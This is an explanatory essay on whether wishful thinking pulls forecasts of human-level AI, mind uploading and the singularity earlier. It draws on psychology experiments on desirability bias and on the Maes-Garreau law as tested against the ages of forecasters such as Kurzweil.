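# Wishful thinking in forecasts of AI and other transformative technology

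## What wishful thinking would do to a technology forecast

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly, or expecting it sooner, because one wants it and not because of evidence. Forecasts of powerful new technology seem a likely place to find it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the century, and people have gone on predicting such machines ever since. Some of them hope the machines will cure diseases, make everyone richer or save them personally from death, which gives them a motive to expect the technology early. A fairly small group of researchers has tried to find out from data whether this motive changes the dates people give.

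Most of that work concerns human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Researchers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though their definitions differ. The singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Good gave the usual argument for it, which is that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then do the same. Some people hope to escape death by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Others hope for life extension, meaning medicine that would slow or reverse ageing.

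### The same forecaster without the wish

The philosopher Alfred Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997) describes several ways in which wanting something to be true can distort how a person handles evidence. It compares the distorted reading with the one the same person would have reached "in the desire's absence". In a forecast, wishful thinking is then the gap between the date a person predicts and the date they would predict from the same evidence without the desire. Psychologists call the effect desirability bias. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) defines it as a causal influence of preferences on expectations, so a correlation between what people hope for and what they expect is not enough.

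Suppose a forecaster named Vera is 50 in 2026 and expects to live to 85, in 2061. If she did not care about uploading, her evidence would lead her to predict it for 2070. But she wants it to happen in her lifetime, and she predicts 2055. Her wish has moved her forecast 15 years earlier, regardless of when uploading actually arrives.

It does play a part in her error, which is a different quantity:

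error = (date predicted − date without the wish) + (date without the wish − actual date)

Suppose uploading arrives in 2056. Vera's forecast is off by one year, but without the wish it would have been off by 14. Her forecast is thoroughly wishful yet nearly right, because the wish happened to offset an error in the other direction. If uploading arrives in 2072 instead, she is off by 17 years, while the dispassionate forecast would have been off by only two.

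A biased estimating method can be more accurate on average than an unbiased one because its estimates scatter less. In statistics, a method's bias is the difference between its average estimate and the truth, whereas Vera's 15 years are measured from her own dispassionate forecast. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that a method's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how much the estimates scatter. A method that runs five years early on average, with a standard deviation of five years, has an average squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. An unbiased method with a standard deviation of ten years has a larger average squared error, 100. Hahn and Harris give the real case of a statistician estimating how common a disease is from a small sample. If nobody in a sample of five has it, the unbiased estimate is zero. A standard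 biased method, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives one in seven, and its estimates are closer to the truth on average over the range of possible true rates.

A forecaster's track record cannot show whether her forecast was wishful. Good's machine did not arrive by 2000, but he may have misjudged the difficulty. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) makes the same point about optimism in general. People can underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it, and roulette players can expect their number to come up because they misunderstand chance. To find evidence of wishful thinking, researchers have to compare forecasters who want different things, or want them to different degrees. Even then, a confounder (a third factor that affects both what they want and what they expect) may explain the result.

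Causes other than wishful thinking can produce early dates. A financial interest gives people a reason to make others believe in an early date, whatever they privately expect. Striking dates get more attention, so the early forecasts may simply be the ones that reach the public. Engineers can also fall into the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take, without particularly wanting the result.

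The definition fits less well when the forecaster can affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl restrict desirability bias to events that the person judging cannot influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and may be right to rate her chances higher. People who build or fund AI are in a similar position. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up what they forecast. Some of the link between wanting and expecting at an AI company could therefore be reasonable, but this reasoning doesn't apply to Vera, who only watches from outside.

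### The wish to survive and the wish for a good future

Uploading in 2060 would save Vera and uploading in 2065 would not, so her wish to survive should pull her forecast to before 2061 but have much less effect on how far before 2061 it falls. A 25-year-old with the same evidence can forecast 2070 and still expect to be alive then. If the wish to survive moves forecasts, predicted dates should follow forecasters' own expected lifespans, with older people giving earlier dates than younger ones. The claim that favourable predictions mostly fall within the predictor's lifetime is called the Maes-Garreau law.

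This wish should affect forecasts of some technologies more than others. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by a research group that also surveys AI researchers, argues that the effect should be strongest for events that could fairly directly save a person from death. Uploading and the singularity fit that description, and by the same reasoning so does life extension, but human-level AI does not seem to. This distinction seems roughly right, though it depends on what a forecaster thinks human-level AI would lead to. Someone who expects it to defeat ageing within a year or two has as much reason to want it before 2061 as Vera has to want uploading.

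Most AI researchers do not seem to expect anything so quick. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would be after thirty. A middle-aged researcher with those views could expect to see human-level AI and still doubt that it would save them in time.

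The other wish is for a good future. Someone who expects a technology to do a great deal of good, whether it is a malaria vaccine or AI, wants it sooner at any age. If this wish biases forecasts, people who expect more good from a technology should also tend to expect it sooner. AI Impacts suggests checking for this link for human-level AI. By the same logic, someone who dreads a technology would predict too late a date for it.

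A person can have one of these two wishes without the other. Vera might long for uploading for herself but think it would be a disaster for society. A study that finds no link between people's lifespans and the dates they predict has tested only the wish to survive, and their hopes for society could still be shifting those dates.

### How a wish could move a date

Forecasters cannot simply decide to believe that a technology will arrive in 2055. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that their goal has influenced which memories and rules of inference they used. On this account, wishful thinking affects a forecast through the ordinary steps of making one, and it has more effect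 where the evidence leaves more room for interpretation.

Wishful thinking could first affect the search for evidence. People testing an idea tend to look for what would confirm it. If Vera asks whether anyone could scan a whole brain by 2050, she will collect advances in microscopy. She would find different evidence in the same literature if she asked what might delay uploading until 2100. Mele adds that a person can find obscure support for a favoured view while missing plain evidence against it. His example is a historian who hopes that Plato shared her philosophical position and scours the texts for signs that he did.

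Wishful thinking could also lead a forecaster to recheck unwelcome dates more than welcome ones. Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested people for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Participants who believed the deficiency was bad for them took longer to decide that their test was complete, were more likely to repeat it, and thought it less accurate than did participants who believed the deficiency was harmless. Suppose that Vera's inputs are so uncertain that each estimate she makes has a one-in-three chance of falling before 2061. She accepts an early date at once, but when she gets a late one she suspects a mistake and starts again, making up to three attempts. Even if each estimate is honest, her chance of finishing with a date inside her lifetime is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, assuming the attempts are independent.

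Vague terms give a wishful forecaster even more room to choose the date she prefers. Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when they could do so for every occupation. The two events sound nearly the same, yet the combined forecasts put a 50% chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap shows how much wording can change a forecast, and wishful thinking isn't needed to explain it. "Singularity" is even vaguer. Ray Kurzweil, its best-known forecaster, has long predicted it for 2045, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already under way. The date also depends on which stage a forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first existence from its wide use and from its measurable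 effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains lagged adoption by two to four decades.

Wishful thinking can also affect which model a forecaster chooses. Elster (2013), in *Securities Against Misrule*, writes that people attached to a policy can "shop around for a causal or statistical model" that supports it and then present the policy as the model's conclusion. He thinks this is usually closer to self-deception than to deceit. In AI forecasting, the analyst Ajeya Cotra developed an influential kind of model in 2020 that compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain does. Hers gave a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with updated trends give dates around 2030, and that estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude. The updates may well be improvements, but the inputs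 are so uncertain that a forecaster who wants a particular date can probably find defensible numbers that produce it.

A wish does not necessarily make forecast dates earlier. People sometimes lower their expectations to prepare for disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl list nine ways desire can affect expectation: four can only raise it, two can only lower it, and three can do either. They also argue that people restrain their optimism when they will soon find out whether they were right. That restraint should be weak in Vera's case, since nobody can check her forecast for almost thirty years.

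### What counts as the predicted date

Vera gave a single year, 2055, as people often do in public predictions. This leaves unclear whether she thinks uploading is more likely than not by then or whether 2055 is merely the earliest date she can imagine. Surveys usually ask for more detail. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. The form of the question made a bigger difference than Vera's wish did, and anyone who pools dates from different kinds of question could easily mistake one effect for the other.

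Researchers usually take the 50% year, the year by which a forecaster thinks the technology is 50% likely to have arrived, as the predicted date. But wishful thinking might shift only the 10% year. A person whose 10% year is 2045 and whose 50% year is 2075 may already be satisfied with her chance of living to see the technology, even though her 50% year is late. Comparing 50% years would then miss the effect of wishful thinking.

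Forecasts of "never" are hard to summarise. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw responses from the 2023 survey. Asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent wrote 70. The mean was about 784,000 because some people entered enormous numbers. Of those who instead gave a probability for the next fifty years, half put it at 10% or lower, and at least 15% answered zero. A zero at fifty years is close to "never" and gives no year for a 50% chance. If an analyst drops these people, the remaining dates look earlier than opinion really is, and the sample loses the forecasters who were not swayed by wishful thinking. A median handles these answers better than a mean because it can count "never" as later than every date. Even so, Adamczewski prefers not to report a single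 year. He pools the tasks and occupations questions and gives two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also reports how much the experts disagreed, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

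## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it

Nobody can observe the forecast Vera would have made without her wish, but experimenters can approximate it by giving two groups the same evidence, choosing at random which group stands to gain from an outcome, and comparing what the groups expect. A survey of people's existing hopes cannot rule out confounders. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl, who cite these figures, point out that voters can also come to favour a candidate because he looks likely to win.

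### Card draws

In 1953 the psychologist Francis Irwin published an experiment testing whether undergraduates were more likely to expect an outcome when they wanted it. The experimenter presented a pack of cards and said whether 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them were marked. Each student was told whether drawing a marked card would win or lose a point, then said whether they expected to draw one. Each percentage appeared once in a winning pack and once in a losing pack, so the evidence was identical and only the student's reason to hope differed. Students expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win a point and 48% of the time when it would lose one.

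Irwin took the design from Marks, who had found a far stronger effect in a 1951 study of children. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples, totaling 841 adults, who had made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. They measured the effect as an odds ratio. In Irwin's experiment, the odds of expecting a marked card were 61 to 39 in the winning packs and 48 to 52 in the losing packs, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7. The pooled odds ratio was 2.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.89 to 2.71. At that ratio, if 40% of people predict a card when they don't want it, about 60% predict it when they do.

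The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants in such games might be stating their wishes instead of their expectations, since they had no reason to keep the two apart. Later experimenters responded by stressing accuracy or paying participants for it. The pooled odds ratio was 2.09 in the studies that did so and 2.31 in those that did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Payment doesn't seem to remove the effect, although there were too few studies to rule out a moderate reduction.

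When experimenters asked for probabilities, wanting an outcome had almost no effect, raising its judged likelihood by 0.01 of a standard deviation across nine samples with 286 people (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12). In one of the few exceptions, participants could win a hamburger by drawing the right card out of ten, and hungry participants were more confident of picking the right card than those who had eaten.

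Krizan and Windschitl suggest that someone who knows half the cards are marked can simply give the probability of drawing one as 50%. If asked for a yes-or-no prediction, though, they have no reason to favor either answer, so they may as well name the card they hope for. The effect did tend to be largest in packs with half the cards marked. Irwin's result may therefore reflect how people break ties more than what they believe.

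### Stakes, attention and arousal

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) made the most persistent search for the bias in probability estimates, in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. In their first four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to give one of the colours. The squares and beads were hard to count, so people had to judge by eye. Their estimates were no higher for a colour that would win them money than for one that would lose them money, and in two of the experiments they were slightly lower.

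Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tested less artificial events. People read about two rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract, and would get a ticket for a $75 lottery if one particular rival won. They showed a small bias of 0.15 standard deviations. The bias disappeared when the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more in a week. But in that experiment the researchers also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested this prize may have suppressed the bias.

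Other researchers found more evidence of the effect in contests between people. In two experiments, Paul Price randomly assigned participants to darts teams, and they rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. William Klein offered participants $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round estimation game. They became over-optimistic only if they had first heard that the contestant had won the opening round, which fits the idea that people need some evidence before a wish biases their judgment. But in Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, participants overrated a teammate's chances in easy categories and underrated them in hard ones, with no bias overall. When Krizan and Windschitl pooled five experiments of this kind, with 409 people, they found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small.

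When people stand to win money from an outcome, they may think it likelier partly because the prize draws their attention to it, and not only because they want it. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a certain football team won its match, and those people rated the team's chances higher than people who would be paid if the opponent won. The researchers then repeated the study without money, only drawing participants' attention to one of the teams, and participants again thought that team more likely to win.

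Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed arousal as the explanation instead. He argued that having something at stake excites people, and they mistake the excitement for a sign that the event is likely. This should happen with feared events as well as hoped-for ones. He reported four studies in support, one of them with soccer fans. If he were right, people who dread a technology would expect it too early, just as its admirers do. However, FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that de Molière and Harris could not reproduce the results in 2016 and that their combined analysis favoured no effect.

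### Football fans

Fans of the National Football League (NFL), the main American football competition, care more about who wins than most people care about a point in a card game. Bookmakers also provide an impartial estimate of each team's chances. When Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest asked fans how many games their own teams would win in a season, the average answer was 9.6. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* notes that this comes to 307 wins across the league, 51 more than the number of games.

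*Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed NFL fans through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. The researchers analysed the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. Participants predicted the winner and margin of each game, earned up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and could look up their scores. Participants were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after the researchers controlled for the bookmakers' forecast, the actual result, the quality of the team and how much the fan knew about it.

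Over four months of results, fans got better at telling which games their favourite team would win, but they kept predicting too many wins, and the bias was as strong at the end of the season as after four weeks. It was largest for evenly matched games. When bookmakers gave a team a 50% chance of winning, its fans picked it about 70% of the time.

Massey and colleagues could not assign people to teams at random, so their study is weaker evidence of causation than a card experiment. They asked a random half of the fans how badly they wanted their team to win each week. The same fan was more optimistic in weeks when winning mattered more, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the team. Fans might still have picked their own team out of loyalty without believing it would win.

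Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested that possibility by varying how much money fans could miss out on by answering out of loyalty. They asked 770 fans to predict one game and promised some of them $5 for a correct prediction and others $50. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between teams they were fairly neutral about. Of those with a favourite playing, 81% picked it when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these fans had good reason to pick their team because it was the stronger one. Fans of the weaker team provide clearer evidence of wishful thinking. Their odds of picking the stronger team were about a fifth of the odds among neutral fans.

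Simmons and Massey then looked only at the 313 participants who seemed to believe what they had predicted. These people said they genuinely expected their pick to win, gave it more than a 50% chance, would be surprised if it lost, and were extremely motivated to be accurate. Fans in this group still leaned strongly towards their own teams. The bias was smaller than in the whole sample, so some loyal answers were probably insincere, but most of the bias seems to have reflected real belief.

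### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, combined random assignment with an outcome that people would badly want to avoid. In their first experiment, participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, there was a one-in-three chance of a painful but harmless electric shock within eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shock, and correct answers could earn money, so the best policy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

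A wishful participant will tend to see the safe direction, and so will be less accurate when the patch is dangerous than when it is safe. The researchers measured wishful thinking by this difference in accuracy. In the next three experiments, they replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and varied the task.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Accuracy lost when the pattern was dangerous |
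|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | Losing £1 | Main tilt of eight patches | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Losing £1 | Majority colour of 100 dots | 8.5 points |

Across the four experiments, participants were right on average 78.1% of the time about safe patterns and 69.8% of the time about dangerous ones. The gap widened in every experiment as the patterns became harder to read. In the first experiment, Engelmann and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Confidence shifted by about as much as accuracy did. Wanting an outcome can evidently change the probability people state when they have no exact figure to go by.

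The gap was widest for the hard patterns. If anxiety had simply made people worse at the task, it should have been widest for the easy ones, where people could best tell that they were in danger. Accuracy in trials without any threat also fell between accuracy for the safe and dangerous patterns, as we would expect from wishful thinking.

Paying more for correct answers had little effect. In the second experiment the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Participants offered more money took longer and said they concentrated harder, but extra effort doesn't help much once the patch has disappeared. Counting the dots does help. In the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds, a bonus of £10 instead of £0.05 reduced the gap among those who said they sometimes counted, but not among those who never did.

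In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, half could lose £0.50 on each trial and half could gain £0.50, with the same final sums at stake. The group facing losses was wishful by about 14 points, while the group facing gains was slightly pessimistic, by about 5 points. Some people in the gains group may have been hedging by betting against a gain, so that they could still collect the accuracy bonus if no gain came. Engelmann and colleagues think that anxiety causes much of the bias, and that earlier laboratory studies had mixed results because they mostly offered prizes. One such study, by Mayraz (2011), found wishful thinking, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found the opposite when they repeated it in 2022.

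### Trading comfort against error

Economists often describe wishful thinking as a trade, in which a person gets comfort from a pleasant belief and pays for it in mistakes. Engelmann and colleagues put this into a short model, which fits Vera after a change of labels. Let p be the honest probability that uploading arrives by 2061, and let b be the probability she comes to believe. Each unit of belief gives her comfort C, which is larger if she is anxious or if the thing she fears is very bad. Being accurate is worth M to her. Believing something against the evidence also takes mental effort, which the model represents by λ (lambda), and the effort is greater when the evidence is clear. She ends up with the belief that maximises

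C × b − (M/2) × (b − p)² − λ × (b − p)²

A little more optimism always adds the same comfort, C, but its cost rises with the distance from the honest probability, as (M + 2λ) × (b − p). She stops where the two are equal, so

b − p = C / (M + 2λ)

up to the point where b reaches 100%.

Suppose Vera's honest probability is 35%, with C = 1, M = 3 and λ = 1. Her bias is 1/5, so she believes 55%. That is above 50%, so her predicted date now falls inside her lifetime. If only C, the comfort, doubles, she believes 75%. If instead nobody will ever check her forecast, so that M is zero, she believes 85%. Clearer evidence reduces the bias, so raising only λ to 3.5 lowers her belief to 45%. Bias should therefore be largest when the evidence is ambiguous, the emotional stakes are high and errors have no consequences for the forecaster.

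The experiments support only the part about ambiguity. Engelmann and colleagues raised the payment for accuracy as much as 200-fold and the possible loss 50-fold, and neither change affected the size of the bias as predicted. They suggest that people can easily deceive themselves up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. On this account, Vera believes the most comfortable thing her evidence allows, without weighing anything up, and only better evidence would correct her.

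Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, analyse a more general model in which a person distorts a whole set of probabilities at once. In its best-known case, the person multiplies the undistorted probability of each outcome by e^(u/δ), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here u is how good the outcome would be, and δ (delta) is how hard it is to depart from the undistorted view.

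How this changes Vera's forecast of dates depends on what she wants. If she only wants to survive, every date up to 2061 is equally good and gets the same multiplier. A multiplier of three would raise her probability of uploading by 2061 from 35% to about 62%, without making 2040 any more likely relative to 2055. If she wants the technology for the good it would do, each year is a little better than the one after it, so earlier years get larger multipliers and her whole forecast shifts earlier.

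### Reminders of death

Some psychologists have tried to strengthen the wish to survive by making people think about dying. They usually have one group write about their own death and another about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues reported in 2009 that people reminded of death disagreed more strongly with an essay attacking the idea of human progress. Uri Lifshin and colleagues reported in 2018 that reminders of death increased support for indefinite life extension among less religious people. But people can support life extension without expecting it, and neither result shows that anyone changed a predicted date.

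Reminding people of death may also be an unreliable method. *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated a classic 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans more defensive of their country. It found no effect across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. This does not directly refute the findings on progress and life extension, because the experiment concerned patriotism. But those findings rely on the same kind of reminder, and they are weak evidence that fear of death changes technology forecasts.

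### From the laboratory to forecasts decades ahead

The finding about ambiguity probably applies best to forecasts of AI and other transformative technology. Forecasters have no agreed probability for mind uploading by 2061 comparable to a bookmaker's odds on a game, and they have far more room to disagree about the evidence than participants had about a tilted patch. Most of the studies in which desire did not affect probability estimates gave people a known share of cards or a display they could inspect. These studies therefore offer little assurance that asking AI experts for probabilities instead of a single date prevents wishful thinking.

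The effect of feedback is harder to judge. Long-range forecasters get almost none, which should make the bias worse, but the football fans had plenty and stayed biased. Even if someone could pay Vera in 2061 for a correct forecast, the money probably wouldn't help much either. Payment reduced the bias only where people could settle the question with extra effort. Reading more about brain scanning would not settle Vera's question, and could instead give her arguments for the date she prefers.

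How many years these effects would move a predicted date depends on how spread out the forecast is. If Vera's unbiased forecast gives uploading a 35% chance by 2061 and a 50% chance by 2070, then a bias that adds 15 percentage points to her probability for 2061 makes her median date nine years earlier. For a forecaster whose unbiased probability takes 30 years to climb from 35% to 50%, the same bias would make it 30 years earlier.

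Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains. Death is a loss, and many people are anxious about it, so these results give some reason to expect a bias from the wish to survive. A richer or healthier society looks more like a gain, but a person who worries about climate change or a sick relative may see the same technology as a way to avoid a loss. The threat in the experiments was also at most eight seconds away, while Vera's is 35 years away and may cause her little anxiety on the day she makes her forecast.

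Experimenters cannot randomly assign AI researchers to want human-level AI, as they can randomly give participants a reason to hope for a marked card. People who already want human-level AI have usually read more about it, know others who expect it soon, and may have chosen their careers because they thought it was close. Studies of real forecasters, including the expert panels in Delphi surveys, have to account for those differences without random assignment.

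## Predictions of uploading and the singularity set against their authors' ages

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, made the earliest known comparison of forecasters' predicted dates with their lifespans. She presented it in June 1993 in a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading, and she found that the date each person gave matched the year that person would turn seventy.

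### What survives of Maes's plot

This result comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised Maes at MIT and was in the audience. He described the talk about a decade later in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. He recalled that the years "matched up for each of them", so that every predictor could move into a computer just in time. He did not give names, dates or the number of people Maes had found. Kevin Kelly reports in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data.

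The festival's records do not confirm the finding, but the programme, Ars Electronica's *The 8th Day* (1993), lists Maes on a panel about the desire for immortality on the morning of 16 June, and Brooks on another panel that afternoon. The catalogue, Ars Electronica's *Genetic Art* (1993), includes an essay by Maes on building artificial creatures but nothing by her on immortality.

Kelly writes that the predictors hoped to stay alive until somebody built a superhuman AI, which they thought could develop uploading almost immediately. All of them were men. Maes guessed that women might care less about living on in silicon, because pregnancy and birth already give them a physical experience of making a copy of themselves.

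If Brooks remembered correctly, the match was striking even for a small group. Suppose the predictors were between 25 and 64 years old and, uninfluenced by wishes, were equally likely to name any of the next fifty years. Each would have an 11 in 50 chance, or 22%, of naming a year within five years of their seventieth birthday. If Maes had plotted eight people who chose independently, the chance of all eight doing so would be 0.22⁸, or about one in 180,000.

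But the predictors probably did not choose their dates independently. They read each other's work, and many may have been about the same age. If eight people born around 1950 had all adopted the common estimate of 2020, all eight would have fit the pattern without any wishful thinking. Maes's plot is good evidence of wishful thinking only if the predictors differed widely in age and the older ones predicted earlier dates. Brooks does not mention whether they did.

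Some public statements from the time fit the pattern less well. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the best-known advocates of uploading. In *The Universal Robot*, written for the same festival two years before Maes's talk, Moravec (1991) imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time. He gave no date for the operation, but he expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and more capable successors after 2050. Moravec, born in 1948, turned seventy in 2018, twelve years before the earliest of those dates.

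Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and a colleague of Maes at MIT, was more hopeful. In about 1992 he told an interviewer that he was writing a novel set in 2023, in which people could copy their brains into hardware. He added that if its ideas came true, anyone who lived until then might live for ever. Afflictor's *The Book Is About Ways To Read Out The Contents Of A Person's Brain* reproduces the exchange. Minsky would have been 96 in 2023. Maes's phrase "each of them" therefore seems slightly overstated, though a novel's setting is only a loose prediction, and Maes may have used other statements by Minsky and Moravec or left both men out.

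Larry Yaeger, who simulated artificial creatures at Apple, was 42 when he sat on the immortality panel with Maes. Madzia (1993), in *Frankensteins´ New Successors*, quotes him hoping to copy his whole consciousness into a computer shortly before he died, but admitting that "probably I will never live to see that". Yaeger badly wanted uploading, yet he did not expect it to come in time. He gave no date, so Maes could not have plotted his prediction. Any collection of published dates leaves out people like Yaeger, which creates selection bias because people who make forecasts differ from those who do not.

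### Kelly's list and the two versions of the law

Kelly tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find and charted them against the predictors' birthdates. Assuming everyone lived to 100, half of the predictions placed the singularity before the predictor's death. Kelly had changed the event from uploading to the singularity and raised the age from 70 to 100.

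He combined Maes's idea with a broader one from the journalist Joel Garreau, who had reported in his book *Radical Evolution* on the almost religious hopes surrounding the singularity. Garreau suggested that once people can imagine a technology as achievable, they tend to place it within their own lifespan. This tendency applies to far more than escape from death, but it is harder to attribute to wishful thinking, because a dispassionate forecaster would also expect a technology that already looks achievable to arrive fairly soon.

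Kelly named the result after both of them. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He sets it one year before the end of the person's life expectancy, so for Vera, who expects to live until 2061, it is 2060. He states the Maes-Garreau law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." Kelly acknowledges that he had not checked many predictions about other technologies. Even for the singularity, he found that only half of the predictions fit the law, and he got that count by assuming everyone would live to 100 instead of using their actual life expectancy.

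People use the law's name for two different claims. The strong version is that predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's death, as Maes apparently found. If this is true, someone born ten years later should predict a date about ten years later. The weak version, which is how Kelly worded the law, is only that the dates fall within the predictor's lifetime. AI Impacts concluded that his list appears to support only a "very weakened version" of the law, that many people expect AI while they are alive.

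The weak version proves little because so many dates satisfy it. If a lifetime is taken to last until age 100, a forty-year-old can satisfy it with any date in the next sixty years. If wishes had no effect and forecasters were equally likely to name any of the next hundred years, 70% of thirty-year-olds would still name a date within their lifetime, as would 60% of forty-year-olds, 50% of fifty-year-olds and 40% of sixty-year-olds. In a group with equal numbers of each age, the share would be 55%, slightly more than Kelly found. If everyone instead expected the singularity in thirty years, for reasons unrelated to their age, everyone under seventy would satisfy the weak version.

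The same problem arises in Vera's case. She will turn 100 in 2076, so both her wishful forecast of 2055 and the 2070 date she would have given without the wish count in favour of the law.

Some of the entries in Kelly's chart are also doubtful, and he gave no references for them. He put the philosopher Nick Bostrom at 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability over much of the century. He put the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at 2005, the early end of a range that ran to 2020. Bostrom turned 31 in 2004 and Yudkowsky turned 26 in 2005, so both entries support the weak version of the law. They count against the strong version if taken at face value, because they fall about forty years before either man would turn seventy. Kelly put Minsky at 2070, when Minsky would have been 143. If Kelly had used the 1992 interview instead, Minsky would have counted as expecting to survive.

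### Ray Kurzweil's dates

Critics who suspect wishful thinking about the singularity usually have Ray Kurzweil in mind. Kurzweil (2006) expected the human species to change radically within forty years. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Born in 1948, he will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he has said openly that he hopes to live to see both. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which gives health advice for surviving until medicine can extend life indefinitely.

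An American man of Kurzweil's age at that time could expect to live to about 80. His date for human-level AI is therefore very close to his expected death, much as the strong version of the law predicts. His date for the singularity is well after his expected death, three years before his hundredth birthday. It passes Kelly's test only because Kelly allowed everyone an exceptionally long life.

The same thing happens with other famous forecasts, including I. J. Good's.

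| Forecaster | Born | Event | Date given | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | 84 |
| Minsky | 1927 | Uploading, in his novel | 2023 | 96 |
| Moravec | 1948 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 | 82–92 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Singularity | 2045 | 97 |

Every date falls between the forecaster's eightieth and hundredth birthdays. These forecasters are well known and not a representative sample, but their dates show how much the result depends on the age chosen as the end of life. Someone who chooses 70, 85 or 100 after seeing the dates can make the law look false or true. To avoid this, a researcher would have to fix the age in advance or ask forecasters how long they expect to live.

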